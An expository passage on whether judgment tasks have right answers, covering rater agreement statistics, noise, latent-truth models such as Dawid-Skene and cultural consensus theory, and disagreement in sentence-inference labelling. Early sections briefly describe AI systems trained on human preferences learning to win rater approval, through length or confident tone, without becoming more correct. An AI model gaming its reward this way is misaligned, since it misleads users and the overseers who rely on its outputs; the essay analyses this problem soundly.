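# Does a task have a right answer? What rater agreement, expert convergence and later outcomes can show

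## What it means for a task to have a right answer, and four signs of it

A task that calls for judgment may or may not have a correct answer. Suppose one person counts the cells in a blurred microscope image, another forecasts who will win an election, and a third picks the better of two poems. In each case, a second person might well give a different answer. But the dish held some number of cells before anyone looked, and the election will have a winner whatever the forecaster thinks. It is much less clear that the choice between the poems has a correct answer.

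The cell count and the election each have a *fact of the matter*: an answer that is correct whether or not the people asked accept it. They are also *hard-to-verify tasks*, tasks with a right answer that is costly, slow or difficult to check. Somebody would have to pay for a sharper image, or wait for election day. Choosing the better poem is, on the usual view, an *inherently evaluative task*. Its standard of success is itself a judgment of value or taste, with no further answer behind it. Linguists have a name for the disputes this produces, "faultless disagreement". In the example of Kaiser and Rudin (2021), one person says a rollercoaster was scary, the other says it was not, and neither is in the wrong. (Some philosophers doubt that even taste in food works this way, since people acquire new tastes and seem to have reasons for doing so.)

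Many tasks mix the two. A meeting summary can misreport who agreed to what, which is a factual error, and it can also dwell on the wrong points, which is an error of judgment about what matters. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, put labelling tasks on a scale. At one end are things anyone can observe, such as the number of words in a document. In the middle are tasks that written guidelines can define fairly well but that still allow reasonable dispute, such as saying what a picture shows. At the other end, raters (anyone who labels, scores or compares items) have to draw on their own background and beliefs, as when they mark sexist or political language. A single dataset can also be mixed. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, expect most labelling tasks to be hybrids, in which some items confuse everybody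 and others have several coherent readings.

Writing on AI often fails to separate tasks that have no right answer from tasks whose right answer is hard to check. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), a paper on training language models, sorts tasks into "verifiable" ones, with a definite answer to check against, and "non-verifiable" ones, whose criteria are subjective, such as aesthetics or creativity. An election forecast fits neither group, because nobody can check it today but it isn't subjective. The LessWrong forum post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* objects that dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify is like dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike gives three examples of fuzzy tasks: deciding which of two chatbot answers is better or less offensive, whether a statement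 is true, and whether an AI agent harmed somebody during a long job. He allows that such tasks may have no single crisp answer. That seems right for comparing chatbot answers, but it is harder to accept for harm, which either happened or did not, except in borderline cases of what counts as harm.

### Why the difference matters for training AI systems

Developers train AI systems partly through *reward*, a number that the system is trained to increase. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, a program can compute the reward by comparing the system's answer with that solution. For much other work, the reward is based on people's judgments. Raters compare outputs, and developers train a second model to predict which output the raters will prefer. They then train the system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

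If the task has a right answer, human approval is a proxy for it, and a system can learn to win more approval without getting closer to the answer. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) names wordiness and a bias towards length as the standard cases, in which raters tend to favour longer answers and the system learns to write them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which considers AI agents doing safety research on other AI systems, argues that human approval does not indicate correctness at all on hard-to-supervise tasks. Better checking is a sensible remedy when a right answer exists, because it can bring the reward signal closer to that answer. One version, called scalable oversight, does this by, for example, breaking a hard question into parts that people can judge more easily.

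If two readers have each read both poems ten times and still disagree about which is better, there is nothing left to check that would show who is correct. More time may help each of them reach a settled view, since a reader who liked the longer poem at first glance might not like it as much after a second reading. A settled view is therefore better evidence of what a reader likes than a first impression, but someone still has to decide whose judgment should count. Kraus and Kroll recommend that where users need to agree with a system's decisions, developers train and test it on those users' preferences.

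Misclassifying a task can do harm in either direction. A developer who mistakes a hard-to-verify task for a matter of taste will stop looking for the right answer and treat whatever raters like as good by definition. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that biases in preference-based rewards are harder to detect when there is no known answer to calibrate against, and a developer who assumes that no answer exists has no reason to look for those biases. For automated safety research, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that developers could deploy a misaligned AI as a result, before anyone catches the mistake.

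The opposite error is to treat a difference between people as a mistake by some of them. GoEmotions is a collection of 58,000 Reddit comments that raters tagged with emotions. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* discusses the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!", which five raters tagged in five different ways. The dataset's builders kept any emotion that at least two raters had chosen, which left only "approval", a tag that three of the five had not picked. Kucharski concludes that a system trained on such labels learns, at best, the rule the researchers used to combine them. There is arguably a fact about what the commenter felt, but the raters had no way to observe it. So part of the problem may be that "which emotion does this convey?" is two questions, one about the writer and one about the reader.

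### Four signs, and the rival explanations of a disagreement

For cells and elections nobody needs evidence that an answer exists. For the merit of a research paper, the quality of a piece of advice or the wrongness of an act, people disagree about that too, and they look for signs in how judges behave and in what happens later. Four signs come up again and again:

- *Agreement*: different raters, working independently, give the same item the same judgment.
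- *Convergence*: independent judges or panels move towards the same answer as scrutiny increases.
- *Persistence*: disagreement remains after discussion, added evidence or reflection. People usually read this as a sign that there is no single answer.
- *Resolution*: an event or measurement that the raters do not control later settles the question.

The opening examples fit the pattern. People counting cells should converge as the image gets sharper, and the vote count will resolve the forecast. We can expect nothing comparable for the poems. If readers a century from now all prefer one of them, we will have more raters, but not obviously an outcome to check their judgments against.

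A disagreement by itself has many possible explanations. Suppose two people count the cells and report 41 and 47. One of them may have carelessly skipped a corner. The image may be too blurred to show where one cell stops and the next begins. The question may be ambiguous, because nobody said whether to include cells cut off by the edge of the frame. The category may be vague, because a cell halfway through dividing is neither clearly one nor clearly two. None of these four explanations is a reason to doubt that there is a fact about what was in the dish, although a vague category can leave it a little open which number reports that fact. A fifth explanation is that the two people apply different standards, as when one reader of the poems prizes plain speech, the other prizes music, and both know it.

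Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, arrived at a similar list after reviewing 132 publications and interviewing ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They separate error (the rater did not follow the instructions), ambiguity (the instructions do not contain enough information), impossibility (the item does not contain enough information), and subjectivity (the label depends on the rater's values or beliefs). They add identity, for cases where the wrong kind of rater did the work, as when an AI system fills in a survey of human preferences. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives good examples of ambiguity and impossibility. In a text that begins "Berlin decided", a rater could label Berlin as a place or as an organisation unless the guidelines specify how to label a city that stands for a government. Whether a text containing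 a reclaimed slur is hate speech depends on who wrote it, which the text may not reveal.

These causes need different fixes, but people confuse them. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers of labelling projects treated all low-agreement work as error, rejected it in bulk and declined to pay the raters. If the instructions were ambiguous or the items impossible, new raters would have disagreed just as much.

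### Putting a number on agreement

The simplest measure is *percent agreement*, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It misleads when one label is much more common than the others. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) describes a search for mentions of renamed genes in a text of more than 19,000 words and symbols, of which only about 200 qualified. If two raters each marked 200 items and had none in common, they would still agree on 98% of the text.

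*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. Write *A*ₒ for the agreement observed and *A*ₑ for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept to his or her usual proportion of each label. Then

κ = (*A*ₒ − *A*ₑ) / (1 − *A*ₑ).

The numerator is the agreement above chance, and the denominator is the largest value it could take. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is equal to chance, and negative when it is below chance.

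Suppose two raters each say "yes" to 90 of 100 items and agree on 86. By chance alone, both would say "yes" to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the items and "no" to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. It is this low because, although both raters said "yes" to 83 items, they agreed on only 3 of the 10 items to which each said "no". If each had said "yes" to 50 items and they had still agreed on 86, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.72.

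*Krippendorff's alpha* is α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with any number of raters, and with items that only some of them rated. It can also count some disagreements as worse than others, such as scores of 1 and 5 compared with scores of 4 and 5. For the two raters above, alpha is about 0.23, almost the same as kappa. The two differ slightly because alpha pools all the labels to estimate chance disagreement and corrects for sample size.

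There is no natural threshold for a good agreement score. Artstein reports that computational linguists have settled on about 0.8, with some tolerance for lower scores, while other fields accept 0.6. Subjective tasks often score much lower. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) gives a kappa of 0.27 for GoEmotions and 0.46 for HateXplain, a collection of posts labelled for hate speech. Unclear material, such as blurred pictures, can also produce low scores, so a low score isn't a reliable measure of how subjective a task is.

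A coefficient also depends on which items go into it. Artstein and colleagues had four raters score the coherence of a computer character's replies from 1 to 5, and got a respectable alpha of 0.786. Alpha was 0.794 for the character's direct answers alone, but only 0.097, close to chance, for its evasive replies, which made up about half the data. The raters could tell the two kinds of reply apart but could not grade the evasive ones consistently. Artstein compares this to people guessing the weights of elephants and mice. They may be very bad at ranking the animals within either species and still agree nearly perfectly over the whole collection.

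### Reliability, validity and noise

Agreement is evidence of *reliability*, which means that a measurement would come out the same if someone repeated it. *Validity* means that it measures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable but not valid. Artstein treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for correct labels. His argument assumes a labelling scheme that is supposed to define one correct label for each item, and that assumption is in doubt for the poems.

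People can also manufacture agreement. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a UCLA study that sorted television shows by how violent they were. The researchers worked so hard to get raters to agree that *America's Funniest Home Videos* landed in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees, who labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, said her team chose longer passages as the unit to label because that would raise agreement. A remark made three times in an exchange then counted only once, although the repetition may well matter to those who hear it.

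A stricter rulebook will produce agreement on nearly anything, including taste. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) distinguishes a prescriptive view, in which each item has a single correct label, from a descriptive view, in which several readings of the same item can be valid. High agreement under a prescriptive rulebook shows that people can follow the rules, but not whether those rules track a fact or merely stipulate an answer.

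The vocabulary for describing disagreement comes largely from *Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the strategy scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They distinguish bias, the average error of a set of judgments, from noise, the unwanted variation among judgments that should be the same. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* illustrates their three kinds of noise. *Level noise* is a difference between people's averages, as when some judges sentence bank robbers more severely than others do. *Pattern noise* is a difference in how individuals respond to particular cases, as when insurance underwriters put different prices on the same policy. *Occasion noise* is variation within one person, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

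The quantities add up in squares, as *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article applying the book to cancer treatment, sets out:

mean squared error = bias² + noise², and noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²,

with occasion noise as a part of pattern noise. Sibony's own illustration, in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, is a kitchen renovation, where everyone's estimate is too short and no two estimates match. Put invented numbers on it. Three people guess 6, 8 and 10 weeks, and the work takes 12. The average guess is 8, so the bias is −4 and its square is 16. The guesses scatter around their own average with a variance of about 2.7. The mean squared error is about 18.7, the sum of the two. Anyone could have worked out the 2.7 before the builders arrived. The 16, which is most of the error, needed the outcome.

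Scatter is convenient to measure because people can do it without knowing the answer, even for the poems, where no answer may exist. But scatter counts as noise only if it is "unwanted". Sibony defends that word with a case where there is a fact to get right: if two doctors give different diagnoses, at least one must be wrong. Sentencing is different because one can agree with Kahneman that judges should be interchangeable, for the sake of fairness, without believing that each crime has a true sentence. A narrower sense of noise works better for telling error from legitimate difference. It covers only variation that the raters themselves would count as error or accident. A critic who knowingly prefers plain verse adds no noise in this sense, though her scores will increase the pattern term. If her judgment and the opposite one are both legitimate, this is *pluralism*, and reducing the scatter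 would only suppress a legitimate judgment.

### Agreement without truth, and truth without agreement

Raters who share a bias can agree on a wrong answer. Chew and colleagues give an invented example in which two raters check the false claim that a recent study proves coffee cures depression. If the item misleads both raters in the same way, they will agree on the wrong answer, and repeating the check will give the same result. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) suggests a more general cause: people may accept a statement because it sounds confident, or trust a text because its language is complex. If this hypothesis holds, adding more raters of the same kind makes a wrong answer look more certain. Training a system on these raters' judgments makes the problem worse because it rewards the system for sounding confident.

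People can disagree even when a task has a right answer. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported on hundreds of guesses at the weight of an ox in a livestock competition. The guesses differed, but their average was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. The average was close because the errors above and below the true weight cancelled out. People who build datasets often rely on a similar effect when they collect a few labels per item and keep the majority's choice.

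Wong, Paritosh and Bollacker (2022), in *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?*, tested whether those majorities would be the same if the vote were repeated. Northcutt and colleagues had earlier used an algorithm to find items with apparently wrong official labels in ten well-known test sets. They showed each item to five workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked whether they saw the official label, the algorithm's alternative, both or neither. Three votes for the official label alone confirmed it. Wong and colleagues repeated this with five new workers per item on nine of the test sets and compared the verdicts from both rounds. They then ran a pilot with more experienced and better-qualified workers, in two rounds of five, on 100 items from each set.

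| Test set | Same verdict both times | Expected by chance | Alpha | Alpha, better-qualified raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20news (text) | 76.3% | 74.2% | 0.075 | 0.306 |
| Amazon reviews (text) | 64.8% | 62.0% | 0.074 | 0.644 |
| IMDB reviews (text) | 59.0% | 55.9% | 0.071 | 0.379 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 82.5% | 71.7% | 0.384 | 0.457 |
| QuickDraw (images) | 76.7% | 61.9% | 0.387 | 0.668 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 79.9% | 64.8% | 0.428 | 0.777 |
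| MNIST (images) | 86.0% | 70.4% | 0.526 | 0.578 |
| Caltech-256 (images) | 87.2% | 69.3% | 0.582 | 0.756 |
| ImageNet (images) | 71.8% | 50.2% | 0.435 | 0.444 |

On the three text sets, the reliability of the majority verdicts was statistically indistinguishable from chance (alpha of about 0.07), even though the two rounds gave the same verdict on 59% to 76% of the items. Voting did not help because the individual votes contained no signal to combine. It improved reliability somewhat on the images, but no set reached an alpha of 0.6.

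These were the items most likely to be mislabelled, so the figures are weak evidence about the test sets as a whole. They do show that disagreement among raters is a poor reason to conclude that a task has no right answer. The 20news labels, for example, record which online newsgroup each message came from, which is a fact even if raters guess it badly. Judging the sentiment of Amazon and IMDB reviews is more subjective, and Wong and colleagues considered that explanation, but they also suspected that the tasks were poorly defined or poorly run. The pilot gives some support to the idea that they were poorly run, because with better-qualified raters, reliability on the Amazon reviews rose from 0.074 to 0.644, and four of the nine sets passed 0.6.

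It is less clear how much the pilot shows. The old figures compare two experiments run by different teams about a year apart, with somewhat different instructions, while the new ones compare two rounds run by one team, so part of the gain may come from steadier conditions. However, agreement among the five workers within a single round also rose on all nine sets, and that comparison does not depend on matching two teams' work. A doubt that is harder to settle is that experienced workers may have picked up the same habits, and so would agree more without being more correct. Statistical models that infer a hidden correct answer from conflicting labels do not remove this doubt, because they are built on the assumption that such an answer exists.

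## Anaesthetists and folk medicine: models that assume one hidden truth, and tests of that assumption

Before an operation, an anaesthetist judges how fit the patient is for it. Two anaesthetists can judge the same patient differently, and often no definitive test can show who is right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a statistical model that estimates how often each doctor errs without such a test. In their data, five anaesthetists read a standard form for each of 45 patients and placed the patient in one of four fitness categories. One of the five did this three times, several weeks apart, so every patient had seven ratings.

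Walter and Irwig point out that taking the most senior doctor's ratings as the truth biases the estimated error rates of everyone else, because the senior doctor makes mistakes too. Dawid and Skene instead proposed a *latent-truth model*, which treats all the labels as imperfect reports of one hidden correct answer per item. Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from Disagreement*, describe this as possibly the most widely adopted way of handling disagreement in crowdsourced data, the labels that developers buy cheaply from large numbers of people.

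### Estimating the truth without an answer key

In the model, each patient has a true category that nobody observes, and each category has a prevalence, the share of patients who belong to it. Each rater has an error table. For every true category, the table gives the probability that the rater will choose each of the four labels. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, fitted a modern version of the model to the same data. They estimated this table for the anaesthetist who rated everyone three times:

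| True category | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.69 |

An error table is more informative than a single accuracy score. One of the other anaesthetists put patients from category 2 into category 3 about 31% of the time, and into category 1 only 7%. Ratings with a consistent bias like this are still useful, because the model can correct for it.

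The model also assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true category is fixed, so one anaesthetist misjudging a patient should not make another more or less likely to do so. This is a strong assumption here, because all five read the same form. If a form left out a heart condition, all of them would probably have overestimated the patient's fitness, and under the model their agreement would have counted as strong evidence that they were right.

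If we knew the true categories, we could fill in the error tables by counting. If we knew the error tables, we could work out the probable categories. We know neither, so the *expectation-maximisation algorithm* (EM) alternates between the two:

1. Start with a guess at each patient's category, such as the shares of the vote. A patient with four 2s and three 1s starts out as 57% category 2 and 43% category 1.
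2. In the maximisation step, treat these probabilities as fractions of a patient and count. If an anaesthetist rated that patient 2, add 0.57 to her cell for "true 2, rated 2" and 0.43 to her cell for "true 1, rated 2". Divide each cell by its row total to get new error tables, and average the probabilities over all patients to get the prevalences.
3. In the expectation step, use the new tables and prevalences to recalculate the probability of each category for each patient.
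4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977) set out the general method in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*. They showed that the likelihood, the probability of the observed ratings under the model, never falls from one round to the next. The algorithm can still get stuck at a solution that is better only than those close to it, so the result can depend on the starting guess.

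Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. It multiplies each category's prevalence by the probability that each rater would give the label they gave if that category were the true one, then divides by the total over all categories. Suppose three raters answer a yes-or-no question. The first is right 90% of the time and the other two are right 60% of the time, whatever the true answer is. The first says yes and the others say no. If the answer is yes, the probability of these responses is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If the answer is no, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. If yes and no are equally prevalent, the probability of yes is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, although a majority vote would have given no.

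That calculation treats the accuracies as known, but in practice they are estimates. One of the 45 patients did get three 1s and four 2s. Using the single best-fitting set of error tables, Pullin and colleagues put this patient in category 2 with probability 0.98. When they averaged over all the tables plausible given the data, the probability fell to 0.62. For 40 of the 45 patients, however, there was almost no doubt about the category even after averaging.

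The ratings also can't show that the raters are mostly right. If every answer in a yes-or-no answer key were reversed, and the raters were assumed to be nearly always wrong instead of nearly always right, the model would fit the ratings exactly as well. With EM, the starting guess usually determines which version results, and that guess is based on what most raters said. Pullin and colleagues instead use a prior assumption that each rater is right about 60% of the time, with roughly the weight of eight imaginary ratings per category. That assumption is reasonable for anaesthetists, but it doesn't come from the data.

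Later models also allow for some items being harder than others. In GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, the probability that a rater labels an item correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)),

where α is the rater's ability and β, which is always positive, is how easy the item is. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1, but only 55% of the time when β is 0.1. This makes sense for blurred photographs. But GLAD still assumes one correct label per item, so an item that splits the raters because they have different standards will look like a hard item.

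### Two standards and one "true" label

Suppose ten raters label 100 comments as offensive or not offensive. Six apply one standard and four apply another, all without error. The two standards give the same label to 70 comments and opposite labels to the other 30.

To keep the arithmetic short, we give each rater a single accuracy score instead of a full error table and assume even prior odds. The starting guess gives the majority's label a probability of 0.6 on each of the 30 contested comments. Each of those comments therefore counts as 0.6 correct for a majority rater and 0.4 correct for a minority rater, so majority raters score (70 + 30 × 0.6) / 100 = 0.88 and minority raters score (70 + 30 × 0.4) / 100 = 0.82. With these scores, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the majority's label on a contested comment from 0.6 to more than 0.99. After one more round, the majority raters score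 almost 100% and the minority raters about 70%.

The model returns a "true" label for every comment, whether or not one exists. More labels from the same mix of people would only increase its confidence. If three newcomers who shared the minority's standard joined the team, all 30 labels would flip and the model would put the original six at 70% accuracy, even though the comments were the same.

Competing standards also occur in real labelling projects. Uma and colleagues show a photograph from the image collection LabelMe that is officially labelled "street", although every annotator chose "inside city". They consider both labels acceptable, but a latent-truth model would have to pick one, and it would pick "inside city".

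The ten raters' labels contain evidence against the model. If two raters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they should agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the comments, but any two of the minority raters agree on all 100. EM's output does not show this mismatch, so finding it requires comparing the raters in pairs.

### Testing for a shared answer key

Anthropologists built a test from such comparisons. A field researcher who asks people about plants or illnesses often doesn't know which answers their culture accepts or which informants know them best. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) presented a model that estimates both from the informants' answers, now usually called *cultural consensus theory*. The model assumes that one answer key applies to everyone, that informants answer independently given that key, and that all the questions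 are equally hard. In the paper's simulations, even fairly large differences in difficulty had little effect on the results.

Each informant has a *competence*, written *D*, which is the probability that he or she knows the answer to a question. An informant who doesn't know it guesses among the *L* options. Two informants *i* and *j* can give the same answer because both know it, because one knows it and the other guesses it, or because both happen to guess the same thing. Adding up these cases gives

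probability of a match = *DᵢDⱼ* + (1 − *DᵢDⱼ*) / *L*.

If *M* is the share of questions on which the two actually match, we can remove the effect of guessing by calculating (*LM* − 1) / (*L* − 1). On average, this corrected agreement equals *DᵢDⱼ*, the product of the two competences.

This is enough to recover the competences without an answer key. Suppose the corrected agreement is 0.54 between Ana and Beto, 0.45 between Ana and Carla, and 0.30 between Beto and Carla. Then Ana's competence squared is 0.54 × 0.45 / 0.30 = 0.81, so her competence is 0.9, which makes Beto's 0.6 and Carla's 0.5. Three people give three equations for three unknowns, so this solution doesn't test the assumptions. Ten people form 45 pairs, which give 45 equations for only ten unknowns. If the ten don't share an answer key, probably no set of competences will fit all 45 equations well.

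To check the fit, Romney and colleagues put the corrected agreements into a matrix with one row and one column per informant. If there is a single key, then apart from chance variation each row is the same list of competences multiplied by the competence of that row's informant. Factor analysis splits the matrix into patterns called factors, each with an *eigenvalue* that measures how much of the agreement the factor accounts for. A single key should produce one dominant factor, on which every informant has a positive score.

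The rule of thumb compares the first eigenvalue with the second. Romney and colleagues require the first to be "several times" as large, with the remaining factors small and decreasing slowly. They do not set a threshold, but later users often require a ratio of at least three to one.

They tested the method on questions with known answers by giving 41 students a true-or-false quiz of 40 general-knowledge statements. The first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71, a ratio of about five to one. The competences they estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores, and the reconstructed key was right on 39 of the 40 statements. Even with only four students, two strong and two weak, the method got 37 right.

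The ten raters of offensive comments fail the three-to-one rule. Raters with the same standard always agree, so their corrected agreement is 1. Raters with different standards agree on 70% of comments, a corrected agreement of 0.4. With ones on the diagonal, the first two eigenvalues of the agreement matrix are 7.2 and 2.8, a ratio of about 2.6. But if the standards differed on only 20 comments, the eigenvalues would be about 8.1 and 1.9, and the raters would pass comfortably. It therefore helps to look at the raters' scores on the second factor as well as its size. In both versions, the six majority raters' scores have one sign and the four minority raters' scores have the other.

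### Contagious illnesses and "hot" or "cold" remedies

Romney and colleagues then applied the test to data that Weller had collected in a Guatemalan town of about 21,000 people. Informants had classified 27 illnesses as contagious or not, and as needing "hot" or "cold" remedies. Many writers had assumed that people across Latin America shared this hot-cold distinction from folk medicine.

| | Contagious or not | Hot or cold |
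|---|---|---|
| Informants | 24 | 23 |
| Share of variance for the first four factors | 0.69, 0.08, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.23, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 |
| Informants with a negative score on the first factor | 0 | 11 |
| Average correlation between two informants | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Illnesses that everyone classified the same way | 9 | 0 |

For contagion, the first factor was more than eight times as large as the second, and the informants' average competence was 0.82. For hot and cold, the first two factors were about the same size. To test whether the informants belonged to two cultures with different hot-cold systems, Romney and colleagues analysed the 12 people with positive scores separately. This group had no dominant factor either (0.24 against 0.22). They concluded that the informants had no coherent set of shared beliefs about which illnesses need hot or cold medicines.

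That conclusion applies to the list of illnesses as a whole. The informants largely agreed on some of them, with 20 of 23 giving the same answer for rheumatism and 20 of 23 for allergies. Failing the test also isn't evidence that a question has no right answer, because people who are all guessing share no answer key even when a right answer exists. Wong and colleagues' raters would presumably have failed it on the newsgroup messages, which did have right answers.

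It is harder to say what passing proves. The University of Manchester's *cultural consensus analysis* describes the 1986 paper as showing when "agreement among a set of people equals knowledge". On contagion, the Guatemalan informants passed easily, and the method classified each of the 27 illnesses with a confidence above 0.9999. Polio is contagious, but 17 of the 24 informants had said it was not, so the method presumably classified it wrongly at that level of confidence. The method's only error with the students was similar. Most of them believed that Burton was the surname of the actor who played Spartacus, but the actor was Kirk Douglas.

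In other cases, the shared answer is correct because people share it. Romney and colleagues describe a study by the anthropologist James Boster, who led Aguaruna informants through gardens of manioc, a root crop, and asked them what kind each plant was. Those who agreed most with the others were also the most likely to repeat their own answers when he asked again. The informants could hardly all have had the names wrong, because a plant's name in a language depends on how its speakers use the word.

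Passing the test therefore shows that people share an answer key, but not where the key came from. It may record facts, a convention or a shared mistake. *Cultural consensus theory*, a later guide to the method, describes its output as the "culturally appropriate or correct answers". For manioc names, the culturally appropriate answer is also correct, but for polio it can be incorrect. Raters who all preferred longer chatbot answers, whatever their quality, would also pass the test.

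According to Romney and colleagues, if informants have an average competence of 0.7, nine of them are enough to settle at least 95% of true-or-false questions at a confidence of 0.99. That confidence is about what the shared key contains, and it holds only if the model's assumptions do. Romney and colleagues also advise against relying heavily on the answer to any single question, because the test judges the whole set and can miss a single odd question. They say personal preferences need a different kind of model.

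### Models with more than one answer key

If a group fails the test because it contains two camps, an obvious next step is to allow the model two answer keys. Tian and Zhu (2012) studied tasks that have several reasonable answers, where workers fall into "schools of thought". Their method does not require an official answer. For each task, it counts how many people gave the same answer as a given worker, and treats that number as roughly the worker's reliability multiplied by the task's clarity. This does not fully solve the problem of the outvoted minority, because somebody who belongs to a small school on most tasks will still be rated unreliable.

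Anders and Batchelder (2012) extended cultural consensus theory to allow more than one answer key. Their model assumes that each informant belongs to one of several groups, each with its own key, and infers both the groups and the keys from the answers. To help choose the number of keys, they check whether data simulated from the fitted model have the same pattern of factors as the real data. For the ten raters of offensive comments, a model with two keys would explain all their answers without giving any rater a score of 70%.

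The more recent *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) takes the groups of raters as given and assumes that each item has one true label for each group. When labelling an item, a rater either gives the group's label or "spams", meaning they answer without regard to it. From the raters' labels, the model estimates each group's answers and how often each rater spams.

Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated data, for which they knew the right answers. The data had 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group, and 500 items with five labels each. They varied the share of items on which the groups disagreed from none to all, and the average rate of spam from zero to 25%. Five methods that assume a single truth, including majority voting and Dawid and Skene's model, recovered the majority's answers well but recovered fewer of the minority's as the groups disagreed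 more often. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' answers. Its estimates of each rater's reliability had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that assumes one truth per item.

This was a favourable test, because the simulated raters behaved exactly as NUTMEG assumes. Even so, NUTMEG overestimated disagreement between the groups when they rarely disagreed and underestimated it when they nearly always did. A NUTMEG result showing that two groups differ on a few items is therefore weak evidence that they have different standards. NUTMEG also needs many more labels per item when one group is small. When the minority made up 30% of the raters, five labels per item were enough to recover its answers with 92% accuracy. At 10%, NUTMEG would have needed more than 15 to do as well.

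Ivey and colleagues then used real ratings of how polite or offensive texts were, from people whose gender, age, race and education they knew. They trained classifiers on the labels and compared the predictions with the judgments of people who had not contributed to the training data. For politeness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's judgments better than those trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or the raw ratings. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly.

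Ivey and colleagues looked through the texts rated for offensiveness and found most of them highly subjective, so the offensiveness result is not a sign that people share one standard. Some raters may, for example, mark an encouraging remark as offensive because it contains a swear word. Ivey and colleagues explain the result by saying that the disagreement did not follow demographic lines. NUTMEG needs to know each rater's group in advance and can only find differences between those groups. A woman who judges swearing differently from most other women will look like a spammer, just as the four minority raters looked 70% accurate. Ivey and colleagues suggest that developers could group raters by how they label instead, but they did not test this.

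Even with better groups, we still wouldn't know whether each group's answer is legitimate. Suppose the seven Guatemalan informants who called polio contagious had all been nurses, and we had told NUTMEG who the nurses were. It might well have returned two true labels for polio, one for the nurses and one for everybody else, even though only the nurses' label was correct.

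## Sentence pairs: whether disagreement survives more ratings, more context and a second look

Researchers have tried to separate defensible readings from mistakes on a task that looks simple. A rater reads one sentence, assumes it is true, and says whether a second sentence is then true, false or undecided. Computational linguists call this *natural language inference* and use it to test how well AI systems understand language. In the examples given to raters in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019), a woman is on a beach with her feet in the water. It is true that she is outside, false that she is in her living room, and undecided whether her hair is brown.

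People disagree about other pairs. In one, the first sentence describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the second says the person is falling to safety with the parachute. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 labels for this pair. Fifty people answered "true" and fifty answered "undecided". A parachute normally brings people down safely, but this person might be gliding for fun rather than escaping danger.

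The right answer depends partly on what it means for one sentence to follow from another. In formal logic, the second sentence must be true in every possible situation where the first is true. By that standard the answer is "undecided". But computational linguists have mostly used a looser definition, which Pavlick and Kwiatkowski quote from a 2006 paper by Dagan and colleagues. Under this definition, the second sentence follows if somebody reading the first would typically infer that the second is most likely true. The right answer then depends on how people read, and when readers are evenly split, there is no typical inference.

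### Fifty raters and a sliding scale

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski wanted to know whether such splits are just noise. They took 100 pairs from each of five existing datasets and showed each pair to 50 workers on Mechanical Turk. The workers moved a slider from "definitely not true" (−50) to "definitely true" (50), with "undecided" in the middle. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski then dropped 37 workers with too few usable ratings and 14 whose ratings bore little relation to other people's. (The second filter could also remove somebody with an unusual but consistent way of reading.) That left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. The researchers also rescaled each worker's ratings within each batch of 20 pairs, because some people use the ends of a slider more than others.

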